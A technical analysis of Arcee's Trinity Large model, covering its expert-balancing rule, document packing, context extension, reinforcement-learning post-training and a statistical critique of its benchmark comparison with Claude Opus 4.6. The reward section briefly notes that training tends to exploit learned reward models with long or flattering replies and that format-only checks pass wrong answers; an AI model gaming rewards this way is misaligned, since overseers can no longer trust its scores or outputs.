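Arcee set $\lambda$ to 0.0005 and $\kappa$ to 2. The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so small imbalances get small corrections and no correction is larger than 0.0005. The table compares this step with a fixed-step rule that always moves by 0.0005.

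| Expert's load, relative to the average | Change under a fixed step of 0.0005 | Change under SMEBU, before centring and momentum |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens | +0.0005 | +0.00048 |
| 5% under | +0.0005 | +0.00005 |
| 5% over | −0.0005 | −0.00005 |
| Twice the average | −0.0005 | −0.00048 |
| Ten times the average | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

Next, SMEBU subtracts the average of the 256 changes from each change. This stops the biases from drifting up or down together. It doesn't affect which experts the router picks, because it shifts every bias by the same amount. Arcee had already added a similar correction to the old rule for Nano and Mini.

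The last step is momentum, which smooths the changes over time:

$$m_i \leftarrow \beta m_i + (1-\beta)\,\Delta b_i, \qquad b_i \leftarrow b_i + m_i$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, half of a new correction takes effect immediately, a quarter at the next step, an eighth at the step after that, and so on. If an expert alternates between too busy and too idle from one step to the next, momentum cuts the resulting swings in its bias to a third of their size. If it is too busy at every step, the correction reaches almost full size within a few steps.

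Arcee deliberately limited the size of each correction. In preliminary tests, the team tried a rule that corrects in proportion to the imbalance, with no limit. That rule lowered MaxVio quickly but led to instability later. With Arcee's constants, it would move the bias of an expert with ten times its share by 0.009, which is 18 times SMEBU's maximum.

The limit also means that SMEBU cannot correct the bias of a badly overloaded expert faster than a fixed step of 0.0005 would. Lowering a bias by 0.1 takes at least 200 steps, more than an hour of training. If SMEBU prevented the collapse, it probably did so by keeping the biases steadier while the loads were still nearly even. The argument for SMEBU also assumes that each expert has an ideal bias to settle on. The router's scores change throughout training, so that ideal must move as well, and it is unclear how much the old rule's jitter matters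 compared with that movement.

### Which change worked

No controlled test shows which of the changes stabilised the run. Sirovatka and colleagues say they had no time for ablations, in which a team repeats a run with one change left out. The Decoder presents the old balancing rule as the root cause and attributes this to the technical report, which offers it only as a hypothesis. The abstract of AI Council's *Trinity*, a conference talk about the project, lists the switch to SMEBU among "the decisions that actually mattered" but also mentions that the team made six changes at once.

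There is decent evidence that the fixed-step rule has the weakness Arcee described. Wang and colleagues had found that too large a step made the biases fluctuate late in training and worsened the balance. Several groups have since modified the rule or dropped it:

- *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a step that starts at 0.001 and shrinks to zero over the course of training. Reflection found this much more stable, and by the end of pretraining the busiest expert in a layer had on average only 4% more than its share.
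- *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), about a model for brain scans, reports that the original rule did not keep the experts balanced. Its replacement resembles SMEBU, with corrections in proportion to the relative imbalance, centring and a limit, although the limit is on the bias itself and there is no momentum.
- *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study of sparse models at different scales, also found changes to the rule necessary for stable training.

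Hou and Yurtsever come closest to testing the central idea. They trained small models with 16 to 64 experts per layer for 33,000 steps and abruptly switched the training text halfway through. Correcting in proportion to the imbalance kept the loads more even than correcting by a fixed step, both before and after the switch, but the models predicted text about equally well under both rules. Wang and colleagues had also found in 2024 that proportional correction slightly improved balance but not the model, so they kept the fixed step.

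This supports correcting in proportion, but only weakly supports SMEBU as a whole. Hou and Yurtsever used neither a limit nor momentum, and they did not see the later instability that made Arcee add a limit. They also point out that a bias is already a running total of past corrections, so random fluctuations in the load tend to cancel out. The extra smoothing from momentum may therefore add little. Their models were also much less sparse, using one in eight experts per token, while Trinity Large uses one in 64.

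Other evidence suggests that changes on the list other than SMEBU did much to prevent the collapse. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) gives the balancing methods of five recent open models, none of which uses SMEBU. DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3, both very large, still use the fixed-step rule with a small balance penalty like the one Arcee added as its fourth change. Arcee's failed runs used the fixed-step rule without such a penalty, so adding it might well have been enough. However, Moonshot abandoned the fixed step for Kimi K3 because it adapts slowly or oscillates, and now calculates the biases directly from the router's scores.

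Hernanz's experiments suggest that Muon may have been part of the problem. In models with 55 and 108 million active parameters, Muon made the tokens entering the first expert layer similar in a way that led the router to favour the same few experts for all of them. Soon after training started, the busiest expert in that layer received four to seven times an even share of the tokens, compared with about 1.1 times under AdamW. The biases were moving in the right direction but too slowly. Making them move four times as fast removed most of the overload, and a balance penalty with the same weight as Arcee's removed part of it. SMEBU would not have helped here, because its maximum step is half the usual 0.001.

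It is unclear how far this applies to Trinity Large. Hernanz's overload appeared within the first thousand or so steps, while Arcee's runs were stable for about 10,000. Nano and Mini trained with Muon and the old rule and never collapsed. Still, Hernanz describes a very similar failure in early runs of Laguna M.1, another model trained with Muon, whose experts collapsed one layer after another from about 450 billion tokens onwards. Those runs left out a common rescaling of Muon's updates, but Trinity Large left it out too and its final run was stable, so the missing rescaling is not enough on its own to cause a collapse.

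The timing of the collapse is another reason to doubt SMEBU's role. A jittery bias should do the most harm late in training, when the router has otherwise settled, which is why Reflection shrank the step. But Trinity's experts collapsed only about 6% of the way through the planned 17 trillion tokens, when Reflection's schedule would still have had the step at about 99% of its full size. On balance, the sequence penalty is at least as likely an explanation as SMEBU, and a team that copied SMEBU alone would be taking a considerable risk.

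### Mixing long documents more evenly

Just before phase 3, Arcee also changed the order in which text reached the model. Arcee trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the usual way to fill them is to put documents end to end and cut wherever a sequence is full. A 400,000-token collection of code then fills 49 sequences in a row, which pulls the model towards code, and later training steps have to undo the effect. Shuffling the documents beforehand does not help, because each long document still fills consecutive sequences.

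The team's solution was the Random Sequential Document Buffer, or RSDB. It holds several thousand whole documents for each processor, with a bookmark in each one. To fill a sequence, the software picks a document at random, reads on from its bookmark, and moves the bookmark forward. If the document ends before the sequence is full, the software picks another. When the number of documents falls to 4,096, the software refills the buffer to 8,192. The parts of a long document still appear in order, but they are spread over many training steps, and no text is lost.

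The team measured the effect by splitting each training step's text into small batches and comparing the highest loss among them with the average. In small-scale tests, RSDB reduced this gap by 46% and also lowered the loss. It also made extreme jumps in the size of the model's adjustments much rarer. The kurtosis of these sizes, a measure of outliers that is 3 for a bell curve, was 14.6 with RSDB and 187 without it. With ordinary packing, the team needed batches seven times as large to get the gap equally small.

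In Trinity Large itself, the gap shrank by a factor of 4.23 after the switch, and the step-to-step variation in loss fell by a factor of 2.4. These improvements can't all be attributed to RSDB, because Arcee introduced it at the same time as the phase 3 text. That text had a different balance of code, mathematics and web pages, and loss naturally varies less on some kinds of text than on others. The learning rate was probably also falling by then. The small-scale results are better evidence for RSDB, since only the packing differed. RSDB played no part in ending the collapse, which was already over when phase 3 began after about 14.5 trillion tokens.

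No published work seems to have tested RSDB independently. Reflection uses its own packing method, split-shuffle, to address the same problem with long documents.

### Extending the context window

The model had trained only on sequences of 8,192 tokens, far too short for a long agent session, so Arcee continued training on sequences of 256,000 tokens, using a further mix of about 117 billion tokens. The team favored longer documents, keeping 1% of the shortest ones from the pretraining text and up to 90% of those with 128,000 tokens or more. It also added scanned books and papers, and whole code repositories joined into single documents. The repositories were especially useful for understanding code spread over several files. Even with the preference for longer documents, the average document in the mix had only about 3,300 tokens.

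The local attention layers kept their window of 4,096 tokens, and only the global layers had to adapt to longer inputs. In early experiments, the loss recovered much faster this way than when the team also lengthened the local window. Increasing the length in stages brought no benefit, so the team went directly to the full length.

The smaller models had been harder to extend. The team tested them on the same hidden-fact retrieval task it later used for Trinity Large. Trinity Nano scored only 0.38 out of 1 at 128,000 tokens after training at that length. Training on sequences twice as long raised this to 0.548, and better data and settings raised it to 0.864. Trinity Large scored 0.994 at 256,000 tokens and 0.976 at 512,000. At a million tokens it scored 0.42, which means it missed the right fact more often than it found it, so VentureBeat is wrong to say the model remains "performant" at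 that length.

The scores at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens are very good, but the team also used this test to choose its data and settings, because it was quick to run. Making choices based on one score tends to improve that score more than the abilities it is meant to measure. The test is also narrow, since the model only has to copy out an answer that sits in one place in the text and never changes. An agent late in a coding session may have read the same file five times, with edits in between, and needs to work from the latest version and combine it with error messages from elsewhere in the conversation.

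## Post-training: from the January preview to a reasoning model for agents

Arcee post-trained Trinity Large twice, lightly for the January Preview and much more heavily for Trinity-Large-Thinking. The February technical report covers the first round in about a page. Arcee has published little more than a list of ingredients for the second, so outsiders know about it mostly from interviews, launch announcements and the two models' scores.

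### Fine-tuning the Preview

The Preview's fine-tuning used about 20 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth as many as its pretraining. Sirovatka and colleagues combined public instruction data with custom data made up of prompts written by people and synthetic instructions from "stronger teacher models". They don't name these models or say how much text came from them. They also don't say who answered the human-written prompts, though the teacher models probably did.

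Much of the coding data consisted of recorded sessions in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that the team used as a harness. In a session, a model might change a line, run the tests, see one fail and correct the mistake. An ordinary coding example has only the question and the finished program, so it doesn't show what to do when a test fails.

The team fine-tuned the model on sequences of 64,000 tokens and truncated anything longer. A coding session of 100,000 tokens would have lost its last third, including the final tests and the closing message to the user. The fine-tuning data therefore contained no complete example of a job longer than 64,000 tokens, although the model's context window is eight times that length.

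Fine-tuning ran on the pretraining cluster, using a modified version of the pretraining software. Arcee had moved Mini and Nano to its usual 64 processors for post-training, and Atkins told Interconnects that this caused a lot of trouble with mixtures of experts.

### Reinforcement learning without waiting

After fine-tuning came a short stage of reinforcement learning. Each attempt the model makes at a task is called a rollout, which for an agent is a whole session, with every trace, tool call and result. In a common version of the method, the model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and the software compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

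$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while six fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so $A_i$ is 0.75 for the successes and −0.25 for the failures. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts and less likely to produce that of the failed ones, in proportion to the size of $A_i$. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Sirovatka and colleagues do not say which formula they used.

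They ran this stage with prime-rl, Prime Intellect's open-source software. It divides the processors into two groups, one generating rollouts and the other calculating new weights. A small coordinating program sends finished rollouts to the second group and updated weights to the first. Neither group waits for the other. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), a report on a model that Prime Intellect trained with the same software, explains why.

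Waiting wastes a lot of processor time because rollouts vary so much in length. If most sessions in a batch take five minutes and one takes forty, a synchronous system leaves most of the generating processors idle for 35 minutes, and again while the trainer calculates the update. prime-rl instead starts a new rollout whenever one finishes. When new weights are ready, it pauses generation briefly to load them, then continues the unfinished rollouts with the new weights. One session may therefore contain output from several versions of the model.

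The drawback is that the trainer learns partly from text that the current model might not have written. To limit this, prime-rl discards rollouts that span more than a set number of model versions. Long sessions are the most likely to exceed that limit, which is a disadvantage for Arcee because it wants to train long-running agents.

Mixtures of experts add another difficulty. Varun Singh, Arcee's pretraining lead, told Interconnects that the generating software can pick different experts than the trainer does for the same tokens. This is probably because the two programs round numbers slightly differently, which can change which four experts score highest when two have nearly equal scores. The trainer then adjusts experts that were not used to produce the text. Trinity Large is especially prone to this mismatch because it picks experts in 54 layers for every token. Even so, Atkins said that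 the large model was not much harder to train this way than Mini and Nano, apart from the number of processors. The team used half the cluster, about 1,000 processors.

### Where the rewards came from

In this kind of training, an environment is a set of tasks, any tools the model may use, and a way to score the result. Arcee preferred environments where a program could check the result.

Answers to contest mathematics problems are the easiest to check. The opening problem of the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The answer is 70, so a program only has to compare the model's final answer with 70. The tact of a condolence letter can't be checked this way. For prompts without a clear right answer, Arcee used a learned reward model, a second neural network trained to estimate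 how good a reply is.

A learned reward is only an estimate, and reinforcement learning tends to find replies that the reward model scores too highly, often long or flattering ones. A program's check is more consistent, but it rewards only what it tests. Sirovatka and colleagues give one example, strict validation of an answer's format, which a wrong answer in the right format would pass. They don't list the environments, but Atkins put their number at about ten.

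### Where the Preview fell short

OpenRouter's *Trinity Large Preview* recommended the model for creative writing, role-play and voice assistants, and described its training for coding harnesses such as OpenCode, Cline and Kilo Code. But according to VentureBeat, early users found that the Preview sometimes struggled with multi-step instructions in complex environments and could be "underwhelming" as an agent. In an account of its work with Arcee, NVIDIA lists gaps in using tools over many turns, keeping track of context and following instructions during long agent loops.

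These complaints are descriptive, and neither the technical report nor Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the page accompanying the weights, gives a score for the Preview on any agent test. They do fit the model's training, which included little reinforcement learning and no complete examples of very long sessions. The model also had to choose each tool call without first writing out a plan. OpenRouter has had no provider for the Preview since 30 May 2026, so anyone checking the complaints now has to run the weights.

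### What Arcee changed

The most visible change was that the new model reasons before it answers. This was not new for Arcee AI, which had described Trinity Mini as a fully post-trained reasoning model in December 2025.

The fine-tuning data also grew by a factor of more than ten. Atkins told Interconnects in January that the post-training dataset for Trinity Large had 230 billion tokens, up from 20 billion. Because the Preview used 20 billion, the larger figure almost certainly refers to the reasoning model, which was already in training. Before Trinity Large, Arcee's largest fine-tuning dataset had about 5 billion tokens, and Arcee repeated them up to three times.

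This larger run may also have used longer sequences. Atkins said that fine-tuning had required context parallelism, which splits one long sequence across several processors, whereas Sirovatka and colleagues say the Preview's fine-tuning at 64,000 tokens did not need it. If the reasoning model trained on longer sequences, its data could have included long agent sessions that Arcee had to cut short for the Preview.

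Arcee planned to expand its reinforcement learning from ten environments to a hundred. Atkins considered this the most valuable next step and credited the Chinese companies behind MiniMax and GLM with taking long reinforcement learning seriously. Atkins acknowledged that Arcee's pipeline needed much more work. Arcee was "not there yet" on models that make a hundred tool calls before replying, Atkins said, and that would be the next major hurdle after Trinity Large's reinforcement learning was finished.

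Yet only two months later, Arcee AI's Hugging Face page listed "agentic RL", tool-calling records, multi-step agent tasks and reasoning chains as part of the new model's training. Arcee may have brought its plans forward, but it is at least as likely that the agent tasks were much shorter than the hundred-call sessions Atkins had in mind. Arcee has not said how long the training tasks were, which matters to anyone who wants to leave the model running for hours.

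The instructions for running the two models specify different parsers, the programs that extract tool calls from a model's text. The Preview's parser reads the Hermes format, which puts each call in a single JSON object, while Trinity-Large-Thinking's reads the format of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which gives each argument its own pair of tags. Arcee must therefore have converted or replaced its tool-calling data. It probably changed formats because JSON requires special characters for every quotation mark and line break inside a piece of code, so a model has many chances to make a mistake in a long edit.

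Atkins wrote in the launch post that Arcee did the post-training on 1,152 Nvidia H100 processors, which are older than the B300s it had used for the Preview and roughly half as fast. Arcee has not said how long it used the H100s. Running them all continuously for two months would take about 1.7 million processor-hours, compared with 1.6 million for pretraining. Given the difference in speed, that would be about half the computing that went into pretraining, and the real amount was probably well below that.

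### Choosing agents over coding

Arcee aimed at always-on agents partly because it lacked the money and time to build the best open coding model. Atkins added in the launch post that coding was not the only problem worth solving. The choice seems sensible for a company of about 30 people, because training a strong coding model with reinforcement learning requires running the tests of many software projects over and over in isolated environments. Senghaas and colleagues built a separate system for running code because ordinary tools could not handle the volume. Training an agent to sort email or book meetings also requires a simulated environment, but often a much lighter one. The final scores are consistent with the choice, since Trinity-Large-Thinking came last in Arcee's comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

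It is less clear how much the aim shaped the training and how much it just describes the result. Arcee had thought about the trade-off by January, when it told VentureBeat that it was weighing "intelligence vs. usefulness" and did not want a "yappy" model. But as far as the technical report shows, the Preview's agent data was mostly about coding, though developers also use always-on agents to write code.

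Atkins has since argued for training models on the specific harness and workflow they will serve. AI Engineer's *Lucas Atkins*, a profile that lists the topics of a 2026 talk, recommends keeping records of real use and improving the next model with them. Arcee had many such records from the Preview. The launch post says feedback from Preview users helped shape the new model, but does not say whether any of their sessions became training data.

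### Before and after

Arcee has published scores for both models on three of the same tests. Atkins also gave Interconnects approximate scores for the unfinished reasoning model in late January.

| Test | Trinity-Large-Base | Preview | Unfinished reasoning model, January | Trinity-Large-Thinking, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Not published | 24.4 | Mid-80s | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.9 | 63.3 | 75 | 76.3 |
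| MMLU-Pro | 66.0 | 75.3 | 82 | 83.4 |

AIME25 consists of the 30 problems from the 2025 contest. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer even with a search engine. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law, history and engineering.

From the Preview to the April model, the share of wrong answers fell by 95% on AIME25 but by only about a third on each of the other two tests. The Preview's greater room to improve in mathematics therefore does not fully explain the larger gain there.

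The AIME problem about bases shows why written reasoning helps so much. In base $b$, the number written 17 is $b+7$ and the number written 97 is $9b+7$. Since $9b+7 = 9(b+7) - 56$, the first number divides the second only if it divides 56. Because $b$ is above 9, $b+7$ is at least 17, so it must be 28 or 56. The possible bases are therefore 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

Each step is easy but depends on the one before. Trinity puts every token through the same 60 layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of computation before writing the next token. If it writes that $b+7$ divides 56, it can use that result when computing later tokens. It can also test 21 and 49 in the original problem and go back if one fails. Reinforcement learning also suits such problems, because a program can check the answer.

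Many questions on the other two tests depend on knowing a fact. If the model never learned which enzyme a drug blocks, a longer trace will rarely supply it. Reasoning still helps to rule out wrong options, and both tests include calculations, which is probably why the scores rose at all. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, would have been a useful comparison because its questions require little reasoning. The Preview scored 23.9 on it, but Arcee's April table doesn't include it.

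The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from reasoning itself. The April model was also trained on different data, with over ten times as much fine-tuning data and more reinforcement learning. The Preview can also work through problems step by step, since a chat model can write steps in its visible reply. To separate the effects, Arcee would have to train a second model on the same amount of data without reasoning traces, or at least test the April model with its reasoning switched off. It has published neither experiment.

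The January scores complicate Atkins's account of the new model as the result of two more months of post-training. When the Preview came out, the unfinished model had already made more than 80% of the final gain over the Preview on each of the three tests. The later gain on GPQA Diamond amounts to fewer than three questions, which could easily be chance, and the later gain on AIME25 is about three problems.

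Any large improvement over the two months was therefore in agent work. Atkins wrote that the new model is "far better than Preview" at using tools over many turns and following instructions in long runs. That may well be true, since the extra training was meant to improve these skills. But Arcee's tables give scores on tool use and instruction following only for the April model, so they don't show how much it improved.

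### What Arcee has not disclosed

The Hugging Face page for Trinity-Large-Thinking refers readers to the technical report for training details, but the report's post-training section covers only the Preview. Arcee has not published the final model's training environments, rewards, reinforcement-learning algorithm or number of training steps. It also has not described the makeup of the 230 billion tokens or said whether other companies' models wrote the reasoning chains among them. If they did, the scores would be weaker evidence of what Arcee's own reinforcement learning achieved, because a model can learn a great deal about contest mathematics by imitating a stronger model's solutions.

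Even the software Arcee used for post-training is uncertain. NVIDIA writes that Arcee post-trained Trinity-Large-Thinking using NVIDIA's NeMo libraries, but later in the same account it credits NeMo RL, the reinforcement learning library, only with work on Nano and Mini. It does not mention prime-rl, although it quotes Prime Intellect's Johannes Hagemann describing Arcee as a partner in "open models, compute, and RL". Arcee may have used prime-rl again and NeMo for some other part of the work. NVIDIA also writes that Arcee generated synthetic data using CUTLASS, CuTe DSL and cuTile. These are tools for programming NVIDIA's processors and do not generate text, so NVIDIA may mean that Arcee made training examples about writing such programs.

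After the release, Atkins and Singh discussed the post-training recipe and environment design in Ground Zero's *Building Frontier Open Reasoning Models*, a podcast of about an hour and a half. Someone trying to repeat the work would still need the data and code.

Other companies have published much more. Senghaas and colleagues released the training software, recipe and environments for INTELLECT-3, which has 12 billion active parameters and scored 88.0 on AIME25. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* describes a later, improved version of prime-rl that trains the much larger GLM-5 on software tasks of up to 131,000 tokens, using 28 servers. A team post-training Trinity-Large-Base would do better to start from these than from anything Arcee has written about Trinity-Large-Thinking.

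## Reading Arcee's benchmark table against Claude Opus 4.6

Arcee published nine test scores with Trinity-Large-Thinking, next to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and three Chinese open models. Trinity beats Opus on two of the nine. Each of those leads amounts to about three tasks, too few to rule out luck. These are the scores on Arcee AI's Hugging Face page, in per cent:

| Test | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Opus 4.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-5 |
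|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 52.3 | 53.1 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 72.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.3 | 89.2 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 81.6 |
| Tau2-Airline | 88.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| Tau2-Telecom | 94.7 | 92.1 | 95.9 | 84.8 | 98.2 |
| PinchBench | 91.9 | 93.3 | 84.8 | 89.8 | 86.4 |
| AIME25 | 96.3 | 99.8 | 96.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Berkeley function calling, version 4 | 70.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
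| MMLU-Pro | 83.4 | 89.1 | 87.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.2 | 75.6 | 70.8 | 75.4 | 72.8 |

Trinity leads Opus by 6.0 points on Tau2-Airline and 2.6 on Tau2-Telecom, which are two parts of the same benchmark. It trails on the other seven tests, by 1.4 points on PinchBench but by 12.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 12.9 on GPQA Diamond. Of the five models, Trinity comes first on Tau2-Airline and last on IFBench, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified.

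### PinchBench

PinchBench, the source of Arcee's claim to second place behind Opus, began as a side project. According to Kilo's *PinchBench v2*, Brendan O'Leary, who works in developer relations at Kilo, wanted to help people choose a model for OpenClaw. Kilo sells hosted OpenClaw agents and lets customers choose from more than 500 models to run them. The benchmark became widely known in March 2026, when Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang showed it in a keynote.

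PinchBench's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* lists the 23 tasks the benchmark had at the time of Arcee's release. In one, the model is asked in ordinary language to schedule an event and has to create a calendar file with the right date, time, attendees and description. In others, it politely declines a meeting, writes a 500-word blog post, sorts emails by urgency, or recalls something it stored in an earlier session. One task only checks that the model can follow a simple instruction and reply with a greeting.

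A script grades some tasks by checking the files the model leaves behind and the record of its tool calls. Claude Opus grades qualities such as the tone of an email against a written rubric. Other tasks use both methods. Opus therefore helped grade its own work and that of its competitors, and it is unclear whether this affected the scores.

Most of these tasks are short. Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw*, a page of live results, lists an average time of 17 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That seems to be the time for all 23 tasks, or about 45 seconds per task.

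Each task is worth about 4.3 points, so the 1.4-point gap between Trinity and Opus is about a third of one task. Because tasks can earn partial credit, a lower mark for a single blog post could account for the whole difference.

The scores in Arcee's row also appear to be each model's best result. The leaderboard publishes both the best and the average score from many runs of each model. AIToolly's *PinchBench* (2026), a directory entry from late March, lists a best score of 93.3 for Opus 4.6, which matches Arcee's table, and an average of 82.9. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about another company's coding model, includes scores copied from the leaderboard on 25 March. It lists a best score of 86.4 for GLM-5, which also matches Arcee's table, and an average of 80.3. Trinity's 91.9 is therefore probably a best score too, and Arcee has not published an average.

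The KAT-Coder report lists a best score of 87.4 for Opus, with an average of 82.3. Trinity would have ranked above Opus on that version of the leaderboard. Adding a single run at 93.3 to about 17 earlier runs would raise the average from 82.3 to 82.9. So the order of the two models in Arcee's table may depend on one unusually good run by Opus. AIToolly's list may also include unofficial runs, which anyone can submit.

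If Opus had about 18 runs and their scores roughly follow a bell curve, a best score 10.4 points above the average implies a standard deviation of about 6 points. A gap of 1.4 points between two single runs is then almost no evidence of which model is better. A model with more runs has more chances at a high score, so if Trinity had only a few runs, its average may well be higher than Opus's. If it had as many runs as Opus and its scores varied as much, its average is probably about 82.

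Kilo itself advises people who run agents all day to judge models by their average score, "not a lucky peak". The leading models' PinchBench averages were close in March, with Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 all between 80.3 and 82.3 in the KAT-Coder report. A weaker model's best score can be even further above its average. *OpenClaw-Skill* (2026), a study of how to train small models for OpenClaw, reports a best score of 67.5 and an average of 53.8 on the 23 tasks for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters.

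The 23-task version had other faults, which Kilo described in *PinchBench 2.0 is here* when it replaced that version. Nearly every model failed at least one of the tasks almost every time. Grading sometimes started before the record of a session was complete, which led to wrong scores without warning. The leaderboard also averaged only the tasks a run had completed, so a model that did one easy task perfectly could outrank one that scored 94.8% on all 23. There is no sign that Arcee took advantage of this.

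Kilo's new version of PinchBench has 148 tasks. The task set had already started to change within days of Arcee's launch. *ClawGym* (2026), another study of OpenClaw agents, used 30 text-only tasks from a release dated 10 April. Trinity's score of 91.9 therefore can't be compared with most later PinchBench scores.

### Tau2

In Tau2, described by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *τ²-Bench*, the model works as a customer service agent and a second language model plays the customer. The agent receives a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. The customer receives instructions about who they are and what they want. The two then exchange messages.

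The airline part has 50 tasks, such as changing a reservation, and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. *MUA-RL* (2025), about training agents on such conversations, explains that each customer's instructions lead to a single correct outcome under the policy. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) says that to pass, an agent must leave the database in the right state and tell the customer everything they need to know, so an agent that grants a refund the policy forbids will fail.

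In the telecom part, the customer has tools too, because some problems are on the customer's own phone. In one example, a customer reports that mobile data isn't working. The agent looks up the account, asks the customer to read out the phone's status bar, enables roaming on the line and asks the customer to switch mobile data on. The phone is simulated, so a program can check at the end whether it has a connection. Barres and colleagues built 2,285 tasks by combining simple faults, and selected 114 for the test. In some tasks, the customer is a flustered 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms baffling.

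When the benchmark came out in June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks. The lowest telecom score in Arcee's table is 84.8%, so most of the tasks no longer distinguish between the models listed there.

The simulated customer is another source of error. Barres and colleagues reviewed 100 airline conversations and found 13 in which the customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from completing the task. With that customer, a perfect agent would have scored about 87%. Trinity scored 88.0%, so Arcee probably used a better model to play the customer, but it has not named one. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the role, while *MAD-OPD* (2026), a study of how models can learn from several teachers, used Claude Opus 4.6.

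*MAD-OPD* also mentions that a later release of Tau2 corrected more than 75 airline and retail tasks. A model tested on the old release may have lost points on faulty tasks. Arcee does not say which release it used, or whether it ran the other companies' models itself or took their scores from elsewhere. If the scores come from different releases, a gap of a few points may be partly due to the corrections.

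### Function calling, coding and exact instructions

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests a narrower skill. The model receives a request and descriptions of functions, and has to call the right function with the right arguments. In some cases no function is suitable, and the model should make no call. Version 3 added conversations with several turns, and version 4 added tasks that require web search and memory. Trinity scores 70.1, almost the same as GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7, and 6.9 points below Opus.

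SWE-bench Verified tasks are much longer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark as a set of real issues from software repositories, screened by people and graded by running tests on the model's change. Digital Applied (2026) reports 500 tasks from Python projects such as Django and matplotlib. The model has to find the relevant code in an unfamiliar project, edit it and check the result.

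Arcee states in a footnote that all five models ran in mini-swe-agent-v2, a deliberately simple harness in which the model types shell commands. This is the only row for which Arcee says the conditions were the same for every model, so it is probably the fairest comparison in the table. Trinity solved 316 of the 500 issues, the fewest of the five. Kimi-K2.5 was next lowest with 354, and Opus solved 378.

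IFBench has about 300 prompts that set exact requirements for the reply, such as using a particular word a set number of times. The model uses no tools, and a program checks whether its reply meets the requirements.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

A test is a sample of the work a model might do, and a different sample would give a different score. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' scores, written as fractions, and the test has $n$ tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is

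$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

On Tau2-Airline, Trinity scores 0.88 and Opus 4.6 scores 0.82. With $n = 50$, the standard error of the gap is 0.071, or 7.1 points. Trinity's lead of 6.0 points is less than one standard error, and the usual rule of thumb is that a gap has to be about twice the standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The same calculation for the other tests gives the following results. It assumes one attempt at each task.

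| Test | Tasks | Trinity minus Opus (points) | Gap in tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | 23 | −1.4 | 0.3 | up to 7.7 |
| Tau2-Airline | 50 | +6.0 | 3 | 7.1 |
| Tau2-Telecom | 114 | +2.6 | 3 | 3.3 |
| IFBench | about 300 | −0.8 | 2 | 4.1 |
| AIME25 | 30 | −3.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | −12.9 | 26 | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | −12.4 | 62 | 2.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | −5.7 | about 680 | 0.4 |

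The PinchBench figure is an upper limit because scores vary less with partial credit than with pass-or-fail grading. The Berkeley test is left out because its total is a weighted average of several parts, but it has several thousand cases, so a gap of 6.9 points is almost certainly real.

Opus is therefore clearly ahead on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, MMLU-Pro and Berkeley function calling. On the other five tests, which include both of Trinity's leads and its second place on PinchBench, the gap is small enough to be chance. The models may still differ in ability on these five. With only 50 airline tasks, for example, Trinity would have needed a lead of about seven for a clear result, so that test could easily miss a real difference in either direction.

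The formula treats the two scores as independent, although both models faced the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but Arcee has not published results for individual tasks. Even that comparison could provide only limited evidence from one run of the airline tasks. The best case for Trinity is that it solved every task Opus solved and three more. If the models were equally likely to win each of those three tasks, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way.

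More runs would reduce the standard error, and some of the scores seem to be averages over several runs. A single run could not produce GLM-5's 80.5 on Tau2-Airline, because each task is worth two points, but four runs with 161 successes in 200 attempts would. Barres and colleagues also ran each task four times. Trinity's and Opus's scores on both parts of Tau2 match whole numbers of tasks, so they could come from one run or several. If Arcee ran the airline tasks four times for both models, the standard error could fall to 3.6 points at best, and Trinity's lead would still be less than twice that.

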